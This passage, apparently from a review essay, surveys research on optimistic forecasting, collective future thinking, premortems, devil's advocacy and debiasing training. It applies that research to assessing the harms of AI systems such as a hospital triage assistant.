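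An obvious remedy is to have people imagine what could go wrong. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tested this in five experiments in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000). In the first, 78 students chose an assignment due within three weeks, wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete it, and then predicted when they would really finish.

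The students' worst-case accounts contained nearly six problems on average, while the realistic ones contained about half a problem and read much like the best-case ones. But the type of account made no significant difference to when students predicted they would finish. Those who had written a worst case expected to finish 1.4 days before the deadline, compared with 1.1 days for the realistic group and 1.5 for the best-case group. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline.

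People asked to write a worst case may find the result too extreme to take seriously. In the second experiment, 107 students described how they would complete an assignment, then wrote a second and a third account, each time supposing that events had turned out differently. They were free to make the later accounts more optimistic, but these usually contained more problems. The students' final predictions still followed the first account, which made them less accurate. They predicted finishing 1.8 days early and actually finished 1.0 days early, close to the 0.9 days implied by their third accounts. In the third experiment, students who wrote both a best case and a worst case, in either order, predicted no more accurately than students who wrote nothing.

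For the fourth experiment, 98 students wrote about completing their tax returns. The researchers told them whether the story should be optimistic or pessimistic, and whether it should be plausible. In the fifth, other students each read one of these stories and predicted when its writer would finish. The average predictions, in days before the tax deadline, were:

| Type of story | Writer's prediction | Reader's prediction |
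|---|---|---|
| Optimistic and plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic and implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic and plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic and implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

Writers expected to finish earlier after a plausible optimistic story than after an implausible one, but the plausibility of a pessimistic story did not affect their estimates. The statistical evidence for this contrast is borderline. Readers responded strongly to both kinds of story. Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore think writers ignored their pessimistic stories because they wanted to finish early.

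Readers' predictions weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who read a pessimistic story predicted that the writer would finish 6 days early, but the writers finished 13 days early. Those who read an optimistic story predicted 20 days early, but the writers finished 11 days early. The readers' errors roughly cancelled out only because half of them read each kind of story. By analogy, an outside reviewer who sees only an AI team's benefit story may become too confident, and one who sees only a harm story may become too worried.

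Explanations other than motivation are possible. The writers knew more about their own circumstances than the readers did, and some may have had good reasons to discount a story they had invented for an experiment. Newby-Clark and colleagues point out that imagining unwelcome outcomes did change people's forecasts in earlier studies of a presidential election and of students looking for jobs. They suggest that people feel more in control of their own projects and so assume they can overcome any obstacle they foresee. A developer who thinks "if that happens, we'll patch it" makes a similar assumption. It is reasonable when the team would notice the problem in time, but much less so when the harm happens where the team can't see it.

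### Counting hopes and worries

Psychologists use an event-fluency task to measure how quickly good and bad outcomes come to mind, which none of those experiments measured. They first developed the task to study biased thinking in people with clinical problems. *Why is rumination unhelpful in adolescents?* describes the original version, in which participants answered aloud. They had a minute to name things they were looking forward to in the next week, then the next year, then the next five to ten years, and as long to name things they were worried about.

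Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, used a version on a computer that works as follows:

1. The screen shows one of eight cues, which combine self or nation, past or future, and positive or negative. The order is random.
2. The participant types as many matching events as possible, separated by commas.
3. After one minute the screen moves on to the next cue. Nobody can skip ahead.
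4. Raters count the separate events in each answer.
5. The researchers divide the number of positive events by the total number of positive and negative events.

Someone who lists four good and six bad events for the nation's future scores 4/10, or 0.4. A score of 0.5 would mean that good and bad events were equally easy to produce. The score doesn't show whether the participant expects any of the events, so a worry with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as much as one that is almost certain to come true.

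In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, Shrikanth and colleagues (2018) used the task in studies with a total of 691 people to compare how they imagined their own futures and their country's. Americans listed more things they were excited about than worried about in their own lives, but the reverse for the United States. The same pattern appeared for the distant future and in a Canadian sample. Yamashiro and colleagues report that it also held across political affiliations among the Americans. A general tendency for good (or bad) outcomes to come to mind first can't explain these results, because the same person can find good events easier to list for one subject and bad events easier for another under the same conditions.

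The national half of the result has replicated well in Western countries. *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (Yao, Multhaup and Salter, 2025) reviews several replications, including a survey of over 2,000 Americans and a study in France. Yamashiro and colleagues found the same result among 912 Americans and Britons in spring 2020, and again in a second round after governments had lifted their main COVID-19 restrictions.

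People's optimism about their own futures was less stable. In the first weeks of the pandemic, participants in Yamashiro and colleagues' study listed an average of 3.1 good events and 3.2 bad ones for their futures, though they still listed more good events than bad from their pasts (4.1 against 3.2). People's usual hopefulness about themselves can evidently disappear when the news is bad enough. An AI team might likewise find harms easier to list in the month after a widely reported accident.

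Topçu and Hirst, whose study Yao and colleagues include in their review, found an exception for the national future. They asked Americans to list 10 or 15 events from their country's next 50 years, without asking for good or bad ones, and the answers didn't lean either way. In the other studies of the national future that Yao and colleagues tabulate, the researchers asked for good and bad events separately. One exception doesn't prove that the wording made the difference, but the possibility matters for impact assessments. An open question such as "What will this system do?" measures what people mention unprompted, rather than what they can produce when a form has separate boxes for benefits and harms.

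### Chinese participants and national pessimism

People in China generally don't share this gloom about the national future. Yao and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese participants were neutral or positive about their country's future, while Americans were negative about theirs. Those studies often asked participants about both their own future and the nation's, which might have encouraged patriotic answers. Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, therefore asked each person about only one of the two.

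The participants were 226 students at Peking University and 220 other adults. Each person imagined one specific event in the next week, one in the next year and one in 10 to 15 years, then rated how positive each was from 1 to 7. For events in 10 to 15 years, the students' average ratings were 5.4 for their own lives and 5.7 for China, not a significant difference. The other adults' averages were 5.7 and 5.8. All the averages were above the neutral point of 4, even though the researchers collected the data during the pandemic.

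These were ratings of single events, so they aren't directly comparable with counts from a fluency task. A person might first imagine a new high-speed railway but still list more worries than hopes when given a minute. But the contrast with Western samples suggests that people aren't pessimistic about their nation simply because it is a large group. Wang and colleagues mention national identity, satisfaction with conditions in the country and positive news coverage as possible reasons for the Chinese results. They also measured how much control people thought they or their country had over the events. Greater perceived control correlated with more positive events in only one of the four groups, the students who imagined China's future (a correlation of 0.31), so control explains little here.

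Where people are pessimistic about their country's future, the pessimism is hard to shift. Peña and Rajaram (2026), in *Do emotional and social primers change the pessimism in collective future thinking?*, ran four experiments in which Americans read examples of possible national futures before listing their own. The examples were positive, negative or neutral, and some of the positive ones supposedly came from the participants' peers. People listed more worries than hopes in every condition, and by a similar margin. If the imbalance arose because a few alarming ideas came to mind easily, positive examples should have reduced it. It may instead reflect a broader view of where the country is heading, which a short list can't change. Sample benefits and harms on an assessment form might likewise do little to change the balance of what people write, although they could still add specific items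 that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

### Easily imagined but not expected

In *Easy to Retrieve but Hard to Believe*, O'Brien (2013) ran five studies testing a version of the idea that people who can easily think of bad events also expect them. Participants thought of good or bad moments in their past or future and rated how happy they had been or would be. O'Brien was interested in how easily the moments came to mind as well as what they were. Thinking of three events is easy and thinking of twelve is hard, so someone who struggles to recall twelve happy memories may conclude that the period wasn't so happy.

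People thought they had been happier when they recalled good experiences more easily, and unhappier when they recalled bad ones more easily. People who easily imagined pleasant future events also predicted more happiness, but those who easily imagined unpleasant ones did not predict unhappiness. According to *Our Futures Look Bright*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, predicted happiness was the same whether people had thought of three bad events or twelve. Bad events did lower participants' predictions when they imagined a close friend's future.

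According to O'Brien, people discount bad events in their own future because they don't believe the events will happen. But O'Brien measured predicted happiness, so the disbelief is inferred. Someone might fully expect to lose a job but also expect to recover quickly. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask people how likely each event is as well as how it would affect their happiness.

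O'Brien's explanation is more credible because the completion-time experiments found a similar pattern. Although the two lines of research used different tasks and outcomes, in both, people's own bad scenarios had little effect on their predictions about themselves but did affect predictions about someone else. A long list of harms is therefore poor evidence that its writers take those harms seriously.

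### What this suggests about developers and citizens

None of these experiments is about AI, so applying them to AI depends on analogy. A developer assessing its own product resembles a student predicting when she will finish an essay, because both have a plan, a stake in the result and a sense of control. A citizen asked how AI will affect society is more like an American asked about the future of the United States, because both have little control over the outcome and have heard plenty of bad news. If the analogies hold, the citizen should list more harms than benefits, at least in Western countries. The developer should be able to list harms when a form requires it, but listing them should barely change how likely the developer thinks they are.

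The analogy to developers is weaker than it looks, because in the experiments on personal futures the bad events happen to the person imagining them. When a hospital's ranking assistant fails, the injured person is a patient. People do take bad scenarios seriously when they predict someone else's future, so a developer picturing a particular patient might respond more like O'Brien's participants did when they thought about a friend. But the injury is also a failure of the developer's own project, and people seem to discount that kind of outcome. The experiments don't show which way developers would see the injury, and it could depend on whether the question on the form is "What could happen to patients?" or "How could our product fail?"

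Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend from individual to group tasks, where leadership and members' motives could affect both the scenarios and the predictions. A worried member might persuade the others or keep quiet. The citizen's case is also complicated, because "society" is vaguer than a country and people may feel no loyalty to it.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by describing the ranking assistant to the engineers who built it, to engineers from another company and to members of the public. Each person would have one minute to list good outcomes and one minute to list bad ones, in random order, first for patients at one hospital and then for society as a whole. They would then assign a probability to each outcome. If the analogy with personal futures is right, the builders should list about as many harms to patients as the other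 engineers do but give similar harms lower probabilities. If the builders also list fewer harms, their difficulty begins with thinking of harms. The builders might be more hopeful simply because they know the system better, so records from hospitals that already use such a system would help to show whose probabilities were more accurate.

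## Premortems and prospective hindsight

In a premortem, a team uses prospective hindsight: it assumes that its plan has already failed and explains the failure as though it had happened. Asking only what could go wrong may not change what a team expects, since students who wrote a worst-case story about their own essay still expected to finish it early. Managers, engineers and health researchers use premortems. Several guides misdescribe a 1989 finding by claiming that the method makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems. Later trials are few and mostly small, and several measured only how confident people felt about a plan, which is a poor guide to whether they foresaw its problems.

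### The procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for teams at the start of a project. As Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes it, a typical session goes like this:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure.
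4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason. They keep going round the room until the list is complete.
5. After the session, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem on the hospital's ranking assistant, the leader might say that a year has passed and the emergency department has switched the assistant off. A nurse might write that her colleagues stopped rechecking patients at the bottom of the list. An engineer might write that the hospital changed its forms and the assistant began to misread them.

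Klein wants the premortem to help people think of problems and to make them willing to mention ones they have already noticed. In one of his examples, a team was planning software for military air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem may have been useful here mainly because it brought out what people already knew.

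If that is how premortems usually work, they should help most in teams where junior members are afraid to object, and much less when one person fills in an impact assessment alone. They would correct a skew in what people report but do little about a skew in what people can imagine.

### Where the 30% came from

Klein cites one paper, *Back to the Future* (1989), in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events. They varied whether the event was in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or uncertain. Timing made little difference, but certainty had a strong effect. When the event was certain, people gave longer explanations, and a larger share of their reasons were specific happenings. In *The premortem*, a chapter reviewing evidence on the method, Collins puts the increase in the number of reasons at about 30% and notes that the researchers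 did not assess the quality of the reasons.

Imagining that the future has already happened may therefore be unnecessary. A leader who said "this project is certain to fail next year, so tell me why" might get just as long a list of reasons.

Klein's article restated the finding as a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Collins points out that this wording differs from the original result. The word "correctly" turns a count of reasons into a measure of accuracy, and later writers have changed the claim further. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, describes an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-services paper, states that people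 identify future outcomes 30% more accurately. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a pre mortem* replaces the increase with "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is lower than the 50% chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question.

A longer list can be better or worse. Suppose the hospital's team names ten problems in an ordinary review, and four of them later occur. Naming 30% more would make thirteen. If all three additions also occur, the team has foreseen seven problems instead of four. If none does, it has still foreseen four, and the share of its warnings that come true has fallen from 40% to 31%. In that case the extra warnings may do little harm if each takes five minutes to check, but they haven't improved the team's foresight.

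The 1989 result is also not specific to failure. If certainty helps people explain any event, then assuming that a project has succeeded should produce more reasons for success. A premortem would then correct a skew towards benefits only because the team applies the technique to failure and not to success. To find out what assuming failure contributes, researchers need a comparison group that imagines success with equal certainty.

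### Effects on confidence

The premortem's most consistent effect is to make people less confident. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins published a trial in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each of five groups used a different method to evaluate the plan. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either listing pros and cons or listing only cons.

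The premortem group and the group that listed cons both concentrated on problems, so the difference between them suggests that assuming failure has some effect of its own. However, one of the researchers had invented the method, and an independent replication would be more convincing. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. That could be reasonable if the solutions were good, or it could be false reassurance, and we can't tell which from confidence ratings.

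In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott added the missing comparison with imagined success, which they call a "promortem". Their 53 students read an email from their university about a possible security breach, which gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. The students rated their confidence in this plan from 0 to 100. One group then imagined that the plan had completely failed and listed reasons why, another imagined that it had completely succeeded and listed reasons why, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two. Imagining success made no significant difference compared with the unrelated task.

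Perhaps a promortem adds little because people already imagine success when they read a plan, as the essay experiments suggested. But Keysor and colleagues typically had fewer than twenty people in a group, so they could easily have missed a modest rise in confidence. In a second experiment with 43 students, they found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did one in a group, but this study was also too small to rule out a modest difference.

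The students in these trials were judging other people's plans. The results are therefore less surprising than they look, because people take bad scenarios seriously when they predict someone else's future. A harder test is whether a premortem changes what people predict for themselves.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran that test with 2,345 participants in three preregistered studies and a pilot. Participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football (708), set themselves a health goal (615) or solved anagrams (85). Some did a premortem, and others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were given no outcome to imagine. Those who imagined an outcome listed at least two reasons for it. People were less confident after a premortem, especially compared with those who imagined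 success. So people don't always disregard their own bad scenarios, at least when they have to treat the bad outcome as a fact.

Asking people to list reasons for a merely possible failure may not be enough to reduce overconfidence. In 2004 Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about an exam, and more realistic about their preparation for it, after listing reasons why they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tried to repeat the result and could not. Their study was a conference poster, so it isn't conclusive. It also isn't evidence against premortems, because students who list reasons why they might do poorly can still think that they won't.

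### More reasons, and different reasons

If the 1989 result carries over to real planning, a premortem should produce longer lists than other ways of thinking about failure. Researchers at Michigan Technological University tested this by comparing the premortem with a worst-case scenario exercise. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons. People may already know the weak points of a plan they helped to write, which would leave the premortem less to add. In both experiments the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a team might find a wider range of reasons by using both methods than by using either one twice.

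Less encouragingly, Gandhi and colleagues found that people who did a premortem attributed more of their imagined failure to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less to their own skill or effort. This could partly be good judgement, since someone who loses a bet on basketball probably was unlucky. But luck also helps people who win, and those who imagined success were less inclined to mention it.

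An AI team with the same habit would fill its list with careless nurses, dishonest patients and hospitals that ignore the manual, and might overlook what the team itself could do about these problems. For example, designers can make the assistant flag cases that resemble few of its training records, even though they can't stop a tired nurse from trusting the rankings.

The largest collection of real premortems comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. EFCOG reviewed 39 of them, done over almost eight years. Each took about three hours, and together they identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem, with a range of 11 to 60. Project teams normally followed the premortem with a more systematic review of each work activity. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems.

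EFCOG concluded that premortems find risks "far more efficiently than other techniques", but it had no comparison that could support this. The premortem always came first, so it was credited with all the obvious risks. If the systematic review had come first, it might also have found 74% of the registered risks. The later review does show that premortems miss risks, because it found 112 registered risks that they had not.

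The report also compares how serious the two sets of risks were, and gives exactly the same breakdown for both: 6% outside events beyond anyone's control, 13% high, 41% moderate and 40% low. An exact match is unlikely enough that the report may have printed one chart twice. More importantly, the report doesn't identify which risks materialised and which problems nobody had listed, though eight years of records could have shown both.

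Software teams have produced similar counts. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project, and the teams found an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure each. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* describes two premortems on a device that Bettin, Steelman and colleagues were designing. Libraries would lend the device to people with almost no computer experience so that they could talk to a tutor by video. In about an hour and a half, the six-person team listed 30 failures and 33 possible solutions, 15 of which no member had previously considered.

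The team had no comparison group, but its premortem shows how the exercise can change what people think about. One imagined failure was a librarian who made the device sound difficult to use. In discussing such failures, the team realised that it had worked only with librarians who were already enthusiastic about its tutoring programme, and that it needed to design for those who weren't, the kind of unfamiliar people designers find hard to imagine. Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem doesn't guarantee a complete list, and they recommend adding more deliberate methods where the hazards are high.

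### Matching reasons to real problems

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closest to testing foresight itself, in a 2016 experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. According to Collins, the researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

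A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both. Because the plan came from a historical case, the panel could also look for "black swans", hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that the original project had missed. Premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks, were better at finding the black swans, and recommended better changes. Gallop's thesis on the experiment, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests.

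This is much better evidence than a fall in confidence, because the lists were compared with what had gone wrong. But there were only 17 to 25 teams, and they all worked on one case. The comparison also changed more than one thing. In Klein's procedure, people write alone before anyone speaks, and Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that groups brainstorming together come up with fewer unique ideas than individuals do. If the premortem teams wrote alone and the others talked from the start, some of the premortem teams' advantage could come from writing alone rather than from imagining failure. A fairer test would have every team begin with ten minutes of private writing and tell only half of the teams that the project had failed.

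*Premortem light* (2016) measured performance in the task itself. Small teams drawn from 48 cadets in an American university's officer-training programme worked on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for three challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other three. With the premortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, without taking more time overall. The result is encouraging, but the cadets found out within minutes whether their plan worked, whereas a hospital may not discover for years that its AI assistant misranks a certain kind of patient. A plan that avoids immediate errors could still contain an error like that.

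### Lower confidence without better foresight

A premortem can lower confidence even when it tells people nothing new. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people assign a higher probability to an event after being told that it has happened, and called this tendency "creeping determinism". Explaining an outcome apparently makes it seem more inevitable. Asking a team to imagine that its project has failed could have a similar effect, making the team more pessimistic about every project it examines this way, including sound ones.

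An invented example shows why that isn't foresight. A hospital group is planning ten AI projects, of which six will succeed and four will fail. One way to score its forecasts is the Brier score:

BS = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of projects, pᵢ is the stated probability that project i succeeds, and oᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast for the ten projects | Average confidence | Brier score |
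|---|---|---|
| 90% for every project | 90% | 0.33 |
| 60% for every project | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% for the six that succeed, 30% for the four that fail | 60% | 0.06 |

Lowering every forecast from 90% to 60% corrects the overconfidence and improves the score, but the managers still don't know which four projects to stop. They would know from the forecasts in the last row, which have the same average confidence. Researchers who measure only average confidence can't tell these two sets of forecasts apart. Lower confidence can also make forecasts worse. If nine of the ten projects were going to succeed, a forecast of 90% for each would score 0.09, and 60% for each would score 0.18.

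*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measured overconfidence and the ability to spot failures separately, in AI agents instead of people. The agents reviewed finished attempts at software tasks and estimated the chance that each had succeeded. When the researchers told them to search for bugs and ways the attempt could fail, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success shrank from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. The researchers also scored how well the estimates separated successes from failures, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. Claude improved from 0.55 to 0.64, but GPT stayed at about 0.55, so it had become less overconfident with almost no gain in its ability to spot failures. The agents were looking for faults in finished work, which isn't a premortem, but people who do premortems could easily show the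 same pattern.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) also tested directly whether premortem instructions improve forecasting accuracy, again with language models. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, they gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 yes-or-no questions about events due by the end of that year, using 38 different prompts. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. The premortem prompt improved the score by about 0.008 in the main analysis, which could easily be chance. A simpler analysis found an improvement of 0.013, which was statistically significant only before the researchers corrected for the number of prompts tested.

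In a second study, a longer prompt asked the models to imagine that the event had definitely happened, then that it definitely hadn't, and to consider how often similar events occur. This didn't reliably improve their forecasts either. These results don't apply directly to an AI team. A premortem may only help planners who are overconfident, whereas the models had no project to defend and their average forecasts were already slightly below 50%.

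Lower confidence could still be useful if it led people to act on the risks. Gandhi and colleagues gave participants the chance to act, for instance by doing more research or changing a prediction, and found no difference between the premortem and the alternatives. Klein's procedure requires the project manager to go through the list of failures and revise the plan, so a workplace premortem may lead to more action than a private one. Lower confidence may even hurt performance. The University of Delaware's *The Dreaded Group Project* describes research in which teams that expected to do badly from the start took more risks to catch up and performed worse as a result. A team that ends its premortem with a list of failures and no solutions could start with the same expectation.

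### Using premortems on AI systems

The trials with people covered lockdown plans, torpedoes and passwords, but none had a team assess an AI system before release. *Foresight for ethical AI* recommends premortems for AI development. It argues that their main advantage is the types of risk they reveal, especially risks that arise between people and technology and take several kinds of expertise to spot. The library team's experience supports this, but one team's account of its own session is weak evidence for a general claim.

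In a related experiment, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts of an event would disagree. The experiment used 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and one of the 11 prompts for the Metaculus events was a premortem. The questions the models named matched the actual disagreements less often than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the labels at random. For one game, a model expected the forecasts to depend on whether free throws would be decisive, but one of the actual disagreements was about how many times a team had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier game.

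The researchers pooled the prompts, so the result doesn't show whether premortems in particular work, and a disagreement between forecasts isn't the same as a real-world failure. But "free throws could be decisive" has much the same fault as "rankings may be inaccurate". Both are sensible but too general to help anyone find the detail that matters.

A premortem on an AI system can also miss harms, because Klein has the team assume that the project has failed, and a project can succeed while it harms people. A torpedo project mostly avoids this problem. Most of the 30 failures that the library team listed were reasons why the service would not work or nobody would use it, such as a flat battery, a lost charger or a video service that was down. For the hospital's team, failure could mean going over budget or nurses refusing to use the software. The woman with diabetes, whose heart attack the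 assistant ranks low, could come to harm even if average waits in the department have fallen and everyone there is pleased with the software.

To deal with this, the leader could change the instruction: "It is two years from now. The assistant has cut waiting times, other hospitals have bought it, and it has badly injured several patients without anyone noticing. How did that happen?" The team would still treat the outcome as certain, which seemed to matter in 1989, but would explain a harm instead of a commercial failure. Researchers could give some teams Klein's wording and others this one, have all members write alone first, and compare their lists with incident records from hospitals that already use such a system. Other teams could explain an unexpected benefit, also presented as certain, which would show whether harm stories are harder to produce than benefit stories when people try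 equally hard at both.

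## Devil's advocates, red teams and considering the opposite

In a premortem, the people who made a plan imagine its failure. They can also look for problems by considering the opposite, appointing a devil's advocate or bringing in a red team. A nurse manager who believes the hospital's ranking assistant is safe would consider the opposite by asking herself what could make that belief wrong. A devil's advocate is a member of the group assigned to argue against the plan, whatever he or she really thinks. A red team is a separate group that tries to make the plan or system fail. It can test the assistant on hundreds of invented patients and produce a record of those the assistant misranked, which is harder to dismiss than an argument.

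### Considering the opposite

People often accept evidence that supports their side of an issue and find fault with the rest. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that this and several other biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They tested a remedy in two experiments with 150 participants in total, one on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either with direct instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased.

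On an impact assessment form, then, the question "What would we expect to see if the assistant were unsafe?" would probably help more than the instruction "Assess the risks objectively." Considering the opposite would also require a reviewer who is convinced that hospital AI is dangerous to think about how it could be safe, so the method should add harms to an assessment only when the assessor started out too optimistic.

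Considering the opposite can also reduce anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to any figure they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by such a figure after listing arguments against it. Assessors could list arguments against a supplier's claimed error rate before making their own estimate.

Asking people for too many reasons why the opposite could be true can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In their second experiment, with 79 students, those who didn't know the result gave either side about a 48% chance of winning. Those told that one side had won said, on average, that they would have given it a 58% chance beforehand. This effect is called hindsight bias, or creeping determinism.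 Students who first listed two ways the other side could have won answered 54%, but those asked for ten answered 68%. They found it hard to think of ten, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the other side never had much of a chance.

*Integrating Temporal Biases* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2004) reported a similar pattern in predictions about a real exam. Four weeks beforehand, students rated their likely success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale, or 6.9 if they had first listed three ways they might fail. A few minutes before the exam, the rating without a list had dropped to 7.0, but students asked to list twelve ways they might fail gave 8.0. The groups had only about eleven students each, and this is the study that Munnich and colleagues couldn't replicate.

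If the effect is real, a team that has to list harms under thirteen headings could produce a longer list but judge harm to be less likely. Asking five people for two or three harms each might avoid this.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Management researchers have mostly compared devil's advocacy with the "expert approach", in which managers base decisions on their staff's analyses and proposals. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* reports one such experiment, in which participants proposed strategies for a company described in a case study. Some worked with the expert approach, some with a devil's advocate, and others with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also offers a rival plan.

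Early studies of this kind gave conflicting results, and in 1990 Charles Schwenk combined them in a meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), who don't give the size of the effect, he concluded that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In a later experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations (Valacich and Schwenk, *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*).

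*Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy in teams where each member held a clue that the others lacked. The technique led to better decisions than free discussion but caused more personal conflict. Knowledge is often divided this way in hospital teams. A nurse may know that her colleagues skip rechecks, and an engineer may know which patients are missing from the training records.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four decided how much compensation an injured person should receive. Participants sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, but the researchers had written all the messages they received. The participants all favoured a low amount. In some groups, a supposed fourth member made the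 same arguments for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter then considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts that supported their original position.

The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), varied what groups knew about the critic. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. The accomplice was presented either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate assigned by the experimenter, whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of the script, or known to match it. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than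 those who had faced any of the devil's advocates, including the one known to believe the argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth and her colleagues also measured the ideas that listeners came up with after hearing the critic, whereas a hospital can use the critic's own findings. If a devil's advocate asks whether the assistant recognises heart attacks without chest pain, someone can check the records whether or not the critic is sincere. Sincerity probably matters more when the team has nothing to check and must decide how seriously to take a warning.

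A manager can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but can invite a person who already does. The Catholic Church introduced its devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, but decided that his argument was irrelevant. According to Nemeth, dissent makes people think more broadly even when the dissenter is wrong, so a hospital could benefit from a hostile reviewer whose objections mostly fail.

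### Training national risk analysts

Training might make people look for contrary evidence without a prompt or a critic. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this on specialists who assess dangers such as floods, nuclear accidents and terrorism for a European government. The participants were 71 analysts at a conference in autumn 2022 and 118 master's students on risk-related courses. Of these, 56 analysts and 116 students completed both questionnaires properly. Those 56 analysts were more than half of the country's national risk analysts.

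The questionnaires measured confirmation bias by the evidence people chose to test a hypothesis. For example, checking whether any new dikes failed could disprove the rule "every dike that failed was old", but checking whether old ones failed could not. Each participant's score was the share of items answered in a biased way, from 0 to 1. Some items dealt with national risks and others with unrelated subjects.

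The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked together on a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Afterwards they answered a second set of similar questions. Half of each group had the two sets in reverse order, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't look like an effect of the training.

Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups after the training. The change between the questionnaires had a partial eta squared of 0.109, meaning it accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores left after removing the other effects in the analysis. The analysts were less biased than the students, even on questions unrelated to risk, but after the training they still gave the biased answer on more than a third of the items. Both groups considered themselves less biased than the average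 person, and this belief had no relation to how biased they were. Asking assessors whether they are being objective is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

No group answered both questionnaires without the training, so practice with the questions could explain some of the improvement. Participants answered the second questionnaire straight after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

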